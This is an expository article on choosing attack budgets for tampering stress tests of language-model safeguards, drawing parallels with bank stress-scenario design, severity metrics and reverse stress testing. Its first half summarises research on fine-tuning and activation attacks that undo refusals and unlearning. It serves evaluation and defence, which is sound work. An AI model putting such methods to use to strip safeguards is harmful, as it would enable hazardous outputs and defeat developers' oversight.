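# Choosing severe but plausible tampering scenarios for model safety stress tests

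## Background on tampering attacks and stress tests

A tampering test checks whether a language model's safety behaviour survives when someone alters the model itself. Safety behaviour is what developers have trained the model to do to avoid harm, such as refusing a dangerous request or no longer showing hazardous knowledge. A tampering attack changes the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each piece of text), whereas an ordinary attack changes only the prompt. Weights and activations together determine what the model writes in response to a given prompt.

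Tampering matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that the developer of such a model cannot monitor how people use it or recall the copies. To find out what those people could do with it, an evaluator has to assume an attack of a particular strength. Bank supervisors have a similar problem when they test banks against hypothetical recessions and market crashes, which have to be severe but plausible.

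### Refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples paired with refusals or by rewarding it for refusing. It does not target the knowledge needed to answer such requests, whereas unlearning does. Unlearning trains the model further until it performs badly on a "forget set" of texts or facts, using a "retain set" of other material to preserve its other abilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied unlearning to knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. They argued that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a refusal) is of little use against a model that no longer has the dangerous knowledge.

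That holds only if unlearning removes the knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal precisely for questions whose answers nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The information is gone if and only if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) between the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the answer, Y, is zero. This means that, apart from chance variation, the weights would have been the same if the true answer had been the other year. If the weights still depend on the answer, unlearning has only hidden it. To look for hidden facts, Deeb and Roger split the forget set into two groups that share no information, retrained the model on one group, and tested it on the other. Retraining could not have taught the model the second group, so any facts it recovered must still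 have been in the weights. With the unlearning methods they tried, retraining recovered 88% of the original accuracy.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why unwanted abilities survive safety training. Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023 that fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact underneath. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting this passage. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that standard safety training mainly affects the first few tokens (word fragments) of a response, so an attack that gets the model past its opening words meets little resistance. This shallowness is common but perhaps not inevitable, since *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in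 a staged order also made unsafe text much less likely deep into the response. However, in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusals on three models and found none that spread the refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and leaving the behaviour open to small corrections.

A model can also lack a capability because it never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts on dual-use biology out of the training data before training models from scratch, and these models withstood far more retraining than models with safeguards added afterwards. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, sorts unlearning into levels from suppressed output to true forgetting, which it describes as an open challenge. Refusal training seems closer to suppression than unlearning is. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*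 (2026), models trained only to refuse revealed the target information within a few steps of retraining, while unlearned models revealed less of it.

### What an attacker can change

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, sort attacks by the part of the system they change. An input-space attack changes only the text or other input given to the model, for instance by using a role-play story or a string of odd tokens found by an optimiser. A latent-space attack leaves the weights alone and alters the activations while the model runs, for instance by adding a fixed list of numbers to them at one layer. This category also includes attacks on the input embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts each token. An attacker who sets the embeddings directly can choose values that match no word anyone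 could type.

A weight-space attack changes the model's weights, usually by fine-tuning, though pruning (deleting some of the weights) also counts. The change lasts, whereas an attacker must apply a latent-space attack every time the model runs. Others can also copy the fine-tuned model, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

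| | Any user | Customer of a fine-tuning service | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-space attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Latent-space attack | No | No | Yes |
| Weight-space attack | No | Only through the provider | Yes |

A fine-tuning service trains a copy of a closed model on a customer's examples and hosts the result. The customer has no direct access to the weights. The provider can reject suspicious data, but attackers can disguise it, as Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench*, a toolkit and benchmark for tampering attacks. Che and colleagues cite an experiment in which ten training examples were enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) is therefore too narrow in treating changes to weights as a threat to open-weight models alone.

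People with access to a model's weights include those who download an open model, thieves who steal a closed one, and the developer's staff. An evaluator who works with the developer can therefore run a latent-space attack that no customer could. Attacks that use deeper access don't always take more resources. According to *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, people who host a model themselves can manipulate its internal representations with far fewer resources than they would need to retrain it.

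### How evaluators score the result

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as working on a request if a judge marks at least one of up to K responses as a success. The measured rate depends heavily on the judge. On three small models, attacks that translate a request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge was a search for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Many of the apparent successes contained no refusal because the model had translated the request back into English.

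The harmfulness score grades a response from 0 to 1 for how fully and usefully it complies. It comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, where a language model acts as grader and applies the formula

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The grader rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the evaluator rescales both to run from 0 to 1. A response that does not refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Souly and colleagues compared the score with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Its ranking of jailbreak methods correlated with the human ranking at 0.85. The ranking produced by searching for refusal phrases correlated at −0.39, which means it tended to run opposite to the human one. They also found that jailbreaks that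 get past refusals tend to make a model less capable. Evaluators of tampering therefore track both harmfulness and retained capability, which is how much of its general ability the model keeps.

Researchers usually measure unlearning by a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test. Li and colleagues published 4,157 questions on knowledge close to, but short of, what an attacker would need in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Che and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, scores 70% on the biology questions before any unlearning. Successful unlearning lowers the score towards 25%, and a successful attack raises it again. Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they don't treat a high score as proof of danger, since the model may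 be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

Unlearning can succeed without lowering a model's score to the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model can beat guessing with no knowledge of the subject. *SHRED* (2026) reports that many of the questions rely on knowledge outside the texts supplied for unlearning. If so, even perfect removal of those texts might not lower the score to 25%. Because guessing scores above zero, it also distorts ratios of raw scores. A model that fell from 70% to guessing would still keep 36% of its raw accuracy, and the 88% recovery that Deeb and Roger report is a ratio of raw scores. Che and colleagues instead scale their measure of unlearning by the distance between the original score and chance.

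### Why a search over prompts gives only a lower bound

Suppose an evaluator tries a million prompts and records the most harmful response. This gives only a lower bound on how harmful the model's responses can be, because a prompt the evaluator didn't try may produce a far worse one.

More searching raises the lower bound on how badly a model can behave, but it can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Che and colleagues observe that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 such strings, compared with a usual estimate of about 10^80 particles, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long. Many methods guide the search with the model's gradients, which indicate how changing a token would alter the output. But a failed search shows only that this kind of guidance found nothing. Deeb and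 Roger mention that RMU, an unlearning method, resisted many automated attacks but failed against prompts written by people.

Evaluators can also miss failures on prompts they did try, because a model usually samples its words at random and one prompt has many possible responses. If each response fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in K responses is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, that chance is 1% for one response and about 60% for 90. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, on the small model Llama 2-7B. Their grading model counted no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put that share at about 42%.

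The gap between those two figures shows that the floor is only as reliable as the judge, since a judge that mistakes gibberish for help can push the measured rate above the true one. Tampering tests also give only a floor. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model in twenty ways, the largest effect found is a floor for what fine-tuning can do to it, because an untried way may do more.

### The parts of a bank stress test

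A bank stress test estimates whether a bank would have enough capital left after a series of bad events. It begins with a scenario. *Stress testing* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, describes a scenario as a set of economic and financial conditions significantly worse than a baseline. A model then estimates the loan defaults and falls in the value of securities that those conditions (unemployment, house prices, interest rates) would cause. The tester subtracts these losses from the bank's capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors do, and compares the remainder with a threshold that supervisors call the hurdle rate. For example, a hypothetical bank with capital worth 12% of its risk-weighted assets that loses 5 percentage points in the scenario ends at 7%, and passes if the hurdle rate is 6%.

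The scenario in a tampering test describes an attacker's access, method and resources. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete description, written when OpenAI was preparing to release its open-weight model gpt-oss. The adversary has technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Limits on money, training steps or examples make up the attack budget, which sets the severity of the test, as the depth of the recession does in a bank stress test.

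The model of losses used in bank stress tests has no close counterpart in tampering tests. Supervisors cannot put a bank through a recession to see what happens, so they rely on equations and past data. An evaluator can copy an AI model, attack the copy and measure the damage. This is an advantage over banking, but it remains uncertain whether real attackers would choose the same attack, and whether a harmfulness score or a quiz result tracks actual harm.

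In a tampering stress test, a threshold on the model's score takes the place of the bank's capital threshold. An evaluator might require a harmfulness score below 0.2 after the attack, or quiz accuracy within five points of guessing. Banks' hurdle rates can be based on regulatory minimums, but Casper and colleagues find no standard procedure for tampering evaluations, and without one it is hard to agree on a pass mark. Wallace and colleagues used a relative standard, comparing the tampered gpt-oss with models that people could already obtain.

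Supervisors also use reverse stress tests, in which they start with a failure, such as insolvency, and look for scenarios that would cause it. For a tampered model, the failure is a score on the wrong side of the threshold, and the break point is the smallest attack budget that produces it.

### When the assumed attack is too weak or too strong

If one model loses its safety behaviour after 50 steps of fine-tuning and another after 2,000, a stress test must run for between 50 and 2,000 steps to distinguish them. Both models would pass a test of 10 steps and fail a test of 10,000.

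A test that is too weak gives false assurance. The weakest tests involve no tampering. Wallace and colleagues criticise earlier open-weight releases for measuring only how often the released version refuses, when a determined attacker would modify it first. Researchers who do test tampering often choose the attacks used to test their own defences. Casper and colleagues found that such papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, whereas outside teams found that the best defences withstood several hundred fine-tuning steps. One step can use many examples, so the gap may be narrower than it appears, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* also warns against relying on such defences in their current state. Weak tests can also lead developers to build superficial safeguards, because these are enough to pass.

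Very strong attacks make poor stress tests because their outcome is known in advance. Casper and colleagues write that attackers can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. When Hossain and colleagues took the most damaging of nine attacks for each of 21 models, every model's harmfulness score was above 0.74. Past a certain point, the attack also stops measuring safety behaviour. Retraining on large amounts of hazardous text may teach a model facts it never held, which raises its quiz score whether or not unlearning had worked. Deeb and Roger kept their two groups of facts independent to rule this out. The attack may also damage the model so badly that it agrees to every request but cannot help with any of them.

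The budget for a stress test should reflect what attackers can readily do. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, the model that breaks at 2,000 steps offers little more protection than the one that breaks at 50. Choosing the budget that best separates the models, which in the example might be 500 steps, would ignore this and pass the model that breaks at 2,000.

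## What "severe but plausible" means in bank stress tests

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks wrote their own stress scenarios, much as researchers who build defences against tampering often choose the attacks used to test them. Most of the banks' scenarios were too mild. According to the Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), the scenarios that banks called severe typically led to estimated losses of no more than three months' earnings, and usually much less, which was much smaller than the losses that followed.

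The scenarios assumed shocks that were too small and too short, and they understated how far trouble in one market would spread to others. Banks that replayed past market crashes missed the risks in new products, which had not existed during those crashes. Some risk managers proposed harsher scenarios, but boards and senior managers often dismissed them as implausible, so the demand for plausibility helped keep the tests mild.

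The Committee responded by asking banks to give more weight to expert judgement and to test a range of severities, rather than by asking for better estimates of probability. It called such estimates "problematic" because the statistical relationships behind them tend to break down in a crisis. It also told supervisors to question a bank's methods whenever the losses in a test looked unrealistically low.

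The Basel Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) replaced the 2009 document. In the text reissued in January 2026, the principle on scenarios calls for stresses that are "sufficiently severe but plausible" and does not define either term numerically. Scenarios should cover the material risks that a bank or supervisor has identified, and anyone who omits one should explain why. A scenario's variables should be consistent with one another, and a narrative should explain how the scenario captures the risks. The principles also allow scenarios with no basis in past events, for instance when a new vulnerability appears or the historical data contain no severe crisis.

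### Severity, plausibility and impact

Economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) have tried to quantify both severity and plausibility. *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios in EU-wide stress tests* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, 2025) defines severity as the size of the stress relative to a specific reference level, and plausibility as how likely such an extreme event is. It distinguishes both from impact, the capital that banks lose in the scenario.

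In the 2022 stress test scenario announced by the US Federal Reserve (2022), unemployment rises by 5¾ percentage points to 10%. Which of two scenarios counts as more severe can depend on the reference level. The June 2020 scenario was more severe than the December 2020 scenario by the rise in unemployment (6.5 points compared with 3) but less severe by its peak (10% compared with 12.5%), according to figures in the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test 2022* (2022).

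How much capital banks lose in a stress test depends on the banks as well as the scenario. Under the 2022 scenario, the Federal Reserve projected that the tested banks' highest-quality capital would fall from 12.4% of risk-weighted assets to a low of 9.7%, against a required minimum of 4.5%. Figueres and colleagues note that a very adverse scenario may do little damage to banks that are not exposed to its risks, while a milder one can do great damage to banks that are exposed to the risks it contains. Similarly, if a model keeps its safety behaviour through 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, the result shows that the model is robust, not that the attack was mild.

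Two equally severe scenarios can differ in plausibility and impact. In *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (2018, revised 2020), Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez simulated the path of GDP and unemployment from one of the Federal Reserve's 2019 scenarios with two different causes. In one version, a financial shock like that of late 2008 drove the recession. In the other, the cause was anything except a financial shock. Bank profitability fell much further in the financial version, which was also less plausible by their measure. They attributed the lower plausibility to the rarity of financial recessions in their data, which began in 1966.

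### Scoring a scenario against past recessions

The simplest of the ECB measures compares a scenario with history. For each variable, such as GDP or unemployment, Figueres and colleagues give a score of 0 to the average of past mild episodes and 100 to the worst episode, and they place other values on a straight line between the two:

score = 100 × (x − m) / (w − m)

Here x is the most extreme value in the scenario, m is the average extreme value in mild episodes and w is the extreme value in the worst one. Suppose GDP growth fell to −1% in the average mild recession and −5% in the worst. A scenario with a low of −4% would score 75. The index for a whole scenario is an average over several variables. By this measure, the adverse scenarios in the European Banking Authority's EU-wide tests became more severe over time, peaking in 2023 and easing slightly in 2025.

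The result depends on which countries' history supplies the reference episodes. Figueres and colleagues mostly use 12 euro area countries because these have had enough crises to calibrate the scale. They report that scores vary widely when they use other regions. They also compute a version that gives more weight to the variables that reduced bank capital the most in past tests. This helps predict losses, but it makes the severity score depend partly on impact again.

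### Locating a scenario in the tail of a forecast

Growth-at-risk compares the scenario with the percentiles of a GDP forecast. The 5th percentile is the level that GDP has a 5% chance of falling below. Figueres and colleagues estimate the 5th, 10th and 20th percentiles with quantile regression, which fits a chosen percentile of the outcomes instead of their average. The inputs are current GDP growth and an index of financial stress built from 13 market indicators. They judge a scenario by putting its level of financial stress into the equations and seeing where its GDP path falls among the percentiles.

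The GDP paths of the 2023 and 2025 scenarios both fell within the lower tail, so Figueres and colleagues consider both severe but still plausible. The 2025 scenario was more severe by growth-at-risk, contrary to the historical index, because its path went deeper into its tail. The 2023 scenario began during high financial stress, when the range of expected outcomes was already wide. A related calculation also ranks 2025 as more severe, because it took larger shocks to produce that recession. Shocks do more damage when risks such as heavy borrowing have built up, and these risks had eased by 2025.

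These percentiles are conditional on the scenario's financial stress, so they do not give the probability of the whole scenario. If stress that bad had a 10% chance of occurring, and the GDP path then lay at the 5th percentile, the chance of both would be 0.5%.

### The divergence metric

The divergence metric, which Figueres and colleagues adopt from Antolin-Diaz and colleagues, is meant to measure how unusual it would be for unemployment, house prices, share prices and interest rates all to move as they do in the scenario. Neither growth-at-risk nor the historical index measures this, because growth-at-risk covers only GDP and the historical index scores each variable separately before averaging.

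The metric relies on a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each variable from the recent values of all of them. The model treats whatever it cannot predict as random shocks, which usually average zero and have a standard deviation of one. To make the model reproduce a recession, the modeller has to shift these shocks away from their usual distribution. The metric measures the size of the smallest shift that reproduces the recession.

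With n variables and h periods there are nh shocks. Let μ be the list of their averages under the scenario and Σ the matrix of their variances and covariances. The distance from the normal distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

z = ½ (tr Σ + μ′μ − nh − ln det Σ)

If the scenario changes only the averages, z is half the sum of their squares. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues note that z can be used to rank scenarios, but that it is hard to tell whether a given value is large, so they convert it into the bias of a coin.

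Suppose someone tosses a coin nh times. The divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability q is −(nh/2) × ln(4q(1 − q)). Setting this equal to z and solving for q gives the metric:

q = ½ (1 + √(1 − e^(−2z/nh)))

At q = 0.5 the coin is fair, and the scenario requires no change to the shocks. As q approaches 1, the coin lands heads almost every time, and the scenario's shocks look nothing like normal ones. At q = 0.9, the scenario's shocks differ from normal ones as much as tosses of a coin with a 90% chance of heads differ from tosses of a fair coin. This does not mean that the scenario has a 90% or a 10% chance of happening.

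The ECB version first shifts the model's shocks to match the official baseline forecast, then measures the further shift needed to reach the adverse scenario. With eight variables over 12 quarters, the model has 96 shocks for each euro area country. The 2020 scenario scored 0.81, 2021 slightly more, 2023 about 0.93 and 2025 about 0.90.

The table converts these scores into shocks, assuming for simplicity that the scenario changes only the averages. The middle column puts the whole shift into a single shock, and the last column spreads it equally over all 96. Shock sizes are in standard deviations.

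| Metric | One shock only | Each of 96 shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.81 (2020 scenario) | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.90 (2025 scenario) | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.93 (2023 scenario) | 11.4 | 1.2 |

The scale is compressed near the top, so on this assumption the divergence nearly triples between 0.81 and 0.93. The sizes also suggest that the metric is better for ranking scenarios than for estimating their odds. Under a normal distribution, a shock of 10 standard deviations has a chance of about 1 in 10^23, which no supervisor would call plausible, although the ECB model allows for fatter tails, which make large shocks less rare.

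### The case for 0.8 as a lower bound

Figueres and colleagues call a score of 0.8 a sensible lower bound for a scenario intended to be severe but plausible. They rely mainly on a remark by Antolin-Diaz and colleagues, who described a scenario scoring 0.83 as "unlikely but not completely implausible". A stress scenario should be unlikely, so a score in that region or somewhat higher seems reasonable. They add that the 2025 scenario scores above 0.8 across the euro area countries, and they describe the country-level scenarios of 2020 and 2021 as rather mild.

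This is weak support for a threshold. The score of 0.83 came from a scenario in which the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to 1% and held it there for two years, not from a bank stress test. The score also depended on how precisely Antolin-Diaz and colleagues specified the interest rate path. It was 0.83 when they allowed normal forecasting uncertainty around the path, and 1, the maximum, when they removed all uncertainty around the same path.

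Scores also depend on model size. *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs* (Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer, 2026) applies the metric to oil prices during the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz, using a model with 940 shocks. Attributing the paper's severe scenario to an oil supply disruption alone required an initial shock of about six standard deviations, yet the score was only about 0.65. The formula divides the divergence by the number of shocks, so one extreme shock raises the score less when the model includes hundreds of others that stay close to normal. With the ECB's 96 shocks, the same divergence would score 0.89. The model behind the 0.83 scenario had eight variables, like the ECB's, so those two scores are comparable, but a supervisor with a larger model could not use 0.8 as the bound.

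Figueres and colleagues describe their values as reasonable for severe scenarios, but they also set no upper limit on the score a plausible scenario can have.

### Shocks without a precedent

The pandemic caused unprecedented movements in economic data, and the Federal Reserve (2022) had to adjust several of its models for the tests of December 2020 and 2021. All three ECB measures have trouble with such shocks. A tester can extend the historical index beyond 100 for a recession worse than any on record, but a score above 100 is not evidence that such a recession could happen. Growth-at-risk and the divergence metric estimate what is normal from past data, so they tend to rate an unprecedented event as nearly impossible until it occurs.

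A crisis worse than any on record changes the scale. In the earlier example, a scenario with growth of −4% scored 75 because the worst recession on record had reached −5%. If a new crisis took growth to −9%, the same scenario would score 37.5. The test would then look mild, even though a bank that had passed it would be no weaker.

An event that has never happened can still be plausible if there is evidence of something that could cause it. The Basel Committee found that before the financial crisis, retail lenders at some banks were cutting back on subprime mortgages while traders remained optimistic about securities backed by those same loans. Past data on the securities showed little sign of trouble, but the lenders had reason to expect defaults. A scenario based on what the lenders knew would have been plausible even without a precedent. This is presumably why the Committee asks for a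 narrative and for judgement from across the bank, although judgement also led boards to reject the harsher scenarios.

### One number for severity and implausibility

Figueres and colleagues read a high divergence score as a sign of low plausibility. They say that in stress tests it can equally be read as a sign of severity, since adverse scenarios lie in the bad tail of the forecast. They can therefore describe the fall from 0.93 to 0.90 as making the 2025 scenario both more plausible and less severe. A supervisor who wants a severe but plausible scenario would then need the same score to be both high and low.

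A scenario's score can also differ from its severity. The formula squares the averages of the shocks, so it ignores their sign, and an economic boom can score as high as a slump. In the recession with two causes, the version without a financial shock scored 0.68 and the financial version scored 0.86, although GDP and unemployment followed the same path in both. The difference lies in the recession's cause and its effect on banks. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer found something similar with one path for the oil price. The divergence was 11.2 when any combination of shocks could produce the path, and 45.7 when the oil shock alone had to produce it.

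A supervisor can avoid the conflict by using the metric only to judge plausibility and measuring severity separately, for instance by the fall in GDP or the historical index. The supervisor could then use the metric to set a plausibility limit and look for the most severe scenario within it.

### A test in which interest rates moved the wrong way

A scenario can be severe and still leave out the danger that matters. CU Times (2023) reports that, except in 2013 and 2015, the Federal Reserve's scenarios almost always combined a recession with falling inflation and sharply falling short-term interest rates. According to Banking Exchange, the 2022 scenario continued the pattern, with rates falling further than in the year before. Actual rates were rising fast. The American Bankers Association (2022) noted that some financial conditions were already tighter than in the scenario, where mortgage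 rates peaked at 3.8%.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It had used deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice to fund long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. A recession with falling rates would have raised the value of those securities. In late June the Federal Reserve published the results of its 2023 stress test, which again assumed falling rates. *Dispatches From the Last War* (Bank Director, 2023) pointed out that large banks had passed a test of one kind of crisis only months after three banks had failed for unrelated reasons.

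A stricter test of the same kind would not have helped. Raising peak unemployment from 10% to 12% makes the scenario more severe, but it does not expose a bank that loses money when interest rates rise. US unemployment was near its pre-pandemic low in 2022, so an index based on GDP and unemployment would have rated actual conditions as mild. The ECB index does include interest rates, but it scores only the size of the change, because rates have risen in some past episodes and fallen in others. A three-point rise therefore scores the same as a three-point fall.

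Interest rates can't both rise and fall over the same period in a single scenario, so supervisors need more than one scenario to test both. *Supervisory and bank stress testing* (Basel Committee, 2017) describes a 2016 survey in which about four in ten authorities used only one adverse scenario. The Federal Reserve added a broader range of hypothetical shocks in its 2024 test, according to Advisor Perspectives (2024).

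Silicon Valley Bank's failure is good evidence of a gap in the scenarios, but a better scenario might not have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve's 2022 test did not cover it, and the bank's own measures had already given warning. A Federal Reserve review found that the bank had been breaching its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers dealt with a breach by changing an assumption about how long deposits would stay, and over the same period they removed hedges that would have protected the bank against rising rates. The internal watchdog, the Federal Reserve OIG (2023), concluded that examiners should have looked closely at these risks.

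### What the measures need

The historical index needs agreed reference episodes, so someone has to decide which downturns count as mild, which was the worst, and which countries' experience is relevant. Growth-at-risk needs a long and consistent record. The ECB estimates use 100 quarters of data, from 2000 to 2024. Only about five of those quarters can lie below the 5th percentile, and the estimate of the extreme tail depends heavily on them.

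The divergence metric needs a joint distribution, which is a model of how all the variables move together. To judge a scenario with a stated cause, such as a banking panic or an oil embargo, the modeller also has to identify which shocks represent that cause. This takes further assumptions, because data on the variables alone fit many causal explanations.

Banks have decades of economic data but make limited use of such methods to design scenarios. The 54 banks in the 2016 survey drew most often on historical experience and expert judgement, then on supervisors' scenarios and statistical methods.

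## Searching for the worst plausible case or the most plausible failure

A supervisor who writes a stress scenario by hand cannot know whether an equally plausible one would do far more damage. Two kinds of systematic search address this. In a forward search, the supervisor limits how implausible a scenario may be, then looks for the largest loss within that limit. In a reverse search, the supervisor chooses a loss that counts as failure, then looks for the most plausible scenario that causes it.

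*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) builds on work from the 1990s to develop the forward search for loan portfolios. *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (Traccucci, Dumontier and colleagues, 2019) combines both searches in one calculation with three quantities: a scenario, its plausibility and the loss it causes. A fund manager who supplies any one of them can compute the other two.

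### Distance from the average scenario

Both searches need a measure of plausibility, and the usual choice is Mahalanobis distance. This is a scenario's distance from the average scenario, after allowing for how much each risk factor (GDP, say, or an exchange rate) normally varies and how the factors move together. For a scenario r,

distance(r) = √((r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ))

Here μ is the list of the factors' averages and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds their variances and covariances. With a single factor, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With two factors, x and y, that both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and whose correlation is ρ, the formula becomes

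distance(x, y) = √((x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²))

Suppose the correlation is 0.5, so x and y tend to rise together. The scenario (3, 3) then has a distance of 3.46, while (3, −3) has a distance of 6. Both factors move by three standard deviations in each scenario, but the second is much less plausible because they move in opposite directions.

Scenarios at the same distance from the average form an ellipse around it. Breuer and colleagues assume that the factors follow an elliptical distribution, such as the normal distribution or the fatter-tailed Student t, so all scenarios on the same ellipse are equally likely.

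The measure also helps complete scenarios that specify only some of the factors. If a supervisor sets x to 3 and leaves y at its average of 0, the distance is 3.46. Setting y to 1.5, its expected value when x is 3, reduces the distance to 3. Breuer and colleagues show that setting the unspecified factors to their expected values, given the specified ones, always produces the most plausible version of a partial scenario. Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, use the same rule to fill in market scenarios, since a 30% fall in US shares would almost certainly also move bond yields and exchange rates. When returns are not normally distributed, they average returns over past days on which the chosen asset moved by about the prescribed amount, which works only if the record contains such days.

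### The largest loss within a plausibility limit

Suppose a portfolio loses 2x + y, with the same two factors and a correlation of 0.5. A forward search with a limit of 3 solves

maximise 2x + y, subject to distance(x, y) ≤ 3

Scenarios with equal losses lie on parallel straight lines. The worst case is the point where the highest-loss line that still touches the ellipse meets it. For a loss with weights w, the largest loss within distance k is k√(wᵀΣw), which is k standard deviations of the loss. The variance of the loss in this example is 4 + 1 + (2 × 2 × 1 × 0.5) = 7, so the worst loss is 3√7, or about 7.94, at (2.83, 2.27).

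The partial scenario (3, 1.5) is also at distance 3 and loses 7.5, so the search adds little here. It can add far more when losses are not linear. Breuer and colleagues modelled portfolios of 100 one-year loans worth €1 million in total. Some portfolios held euro loans and others held Swiss franc loans, which the borrowers had to repay from income in euros. A hand-picked scenario, in which GDP shrank by 3% and the other factors took their expected values, was at distance 5.42. The table compares the bank's expected profit in that scenario and in the worst scenario at the same distance.

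| Portfolio | Average scenario | GDP shrinks by 3% | Worst case at the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franc loans, weaker borrowers | €16,001 | €15,950 | −€98,101 |
| Franc loans, stronger borrowers | €15,999 | €15,870 | −€95,591 |
| Euro loans, weaker borrowers | €16,000 | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| Euro loans, stronger borrowers | €16,000 | €15,811 | €15,626 |

A manager who tested the franc loans against a deep recession would have seen almost no effect on profit. In the worst case, the franc rises sharply, the borrowers owe more in euros, and many default. The loss exceeds the €80,000 of capital that regulation required for the portfolio.

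Breuer and colleagues identify which factor causes the loss by moving each one to its worst-case value while keeping the others at their averages. For the franc loans to weaker borrowers, with a limit of 4, the exchange rate alone accounts for 65.3% of the worst-case loss, and the interest rate and GDP together account for 0.5%. The remaining third arises only when the factors move together, so a bank that stressed them one at a time would miss it.

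The worst case can depend heavily on the limit. For the franc loans to stronger borrowers, the worst case within a distance of 4 is a weaker franc, which slightly reduces the euro value of the bank's margin and leaves an expected profit of €13,859. Within a distance of 6, it is a stronger franc, with an expected loss of €135,203. A tester who chose 4 would have concluded that the portfolio was safe and that a weaker franc was the main risk. Breuer and colleagues leave the choice of limit to the tester.

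Earlier versions of the method set the limit as a probability, for instance by searching the ellipse that contains 95% of all scenarios. Breuer and colleagues point out that the maximum loss then grows when irrelevant risk factors are added. If one manager describes a bond portfolio with 150 risk factors and another describes the same portfolio with 310, the second will find a maximum loss 1.4 times as large. If the limit is set on the distance itself, adding irrelevant factors doesn't change the maximum loss.

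However, the probability of a scenario falling within a given distance then depends on the number of factors. If the factors are normal, about 99% of scenarios lie within a distance of 3 when there are two factors, but only 47% do when there are ten. A distance that is extreme in a small model can be ordinary in a large one, so a limit chosen for one model does not carry over to one of a different size. The ECB's divergence metric also depends on model size.

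### The most plausible scenario that causes a failure

A reverse search turns the problem round. If a loss of 10 would make the bank in the first example fail, the search solves

minimise distance(x, y), subject to 2x + y ≥ 10

The ellipse now grows until it touches the line where the loss is 10. They touch at (3.57, 2.86), where the distance is 10/√7, or about 3.78. A forward search with a limit of 3.78 would return the same scenario and a loss of 10.

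For this portfolio, the two searches therefore give the same information, but they require different choices in advance. The forward search needs a limit on plausibility, which is hard to justify, while the reverse search needs a definition of failure, which a bank may already have as a minimum capital requirement. For the franc loans to stronger borrowers, a reverse search for a loss of €80,000 would have returned a distance between 4 and 5.42, without anyone having to guess how far to look.

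Both results depend on the covariance matrix. If the correlation is −0.5 instead of 0.5, the variance of the loss falls from 7 to 3, because a rise in x usually comes with a fall in y.

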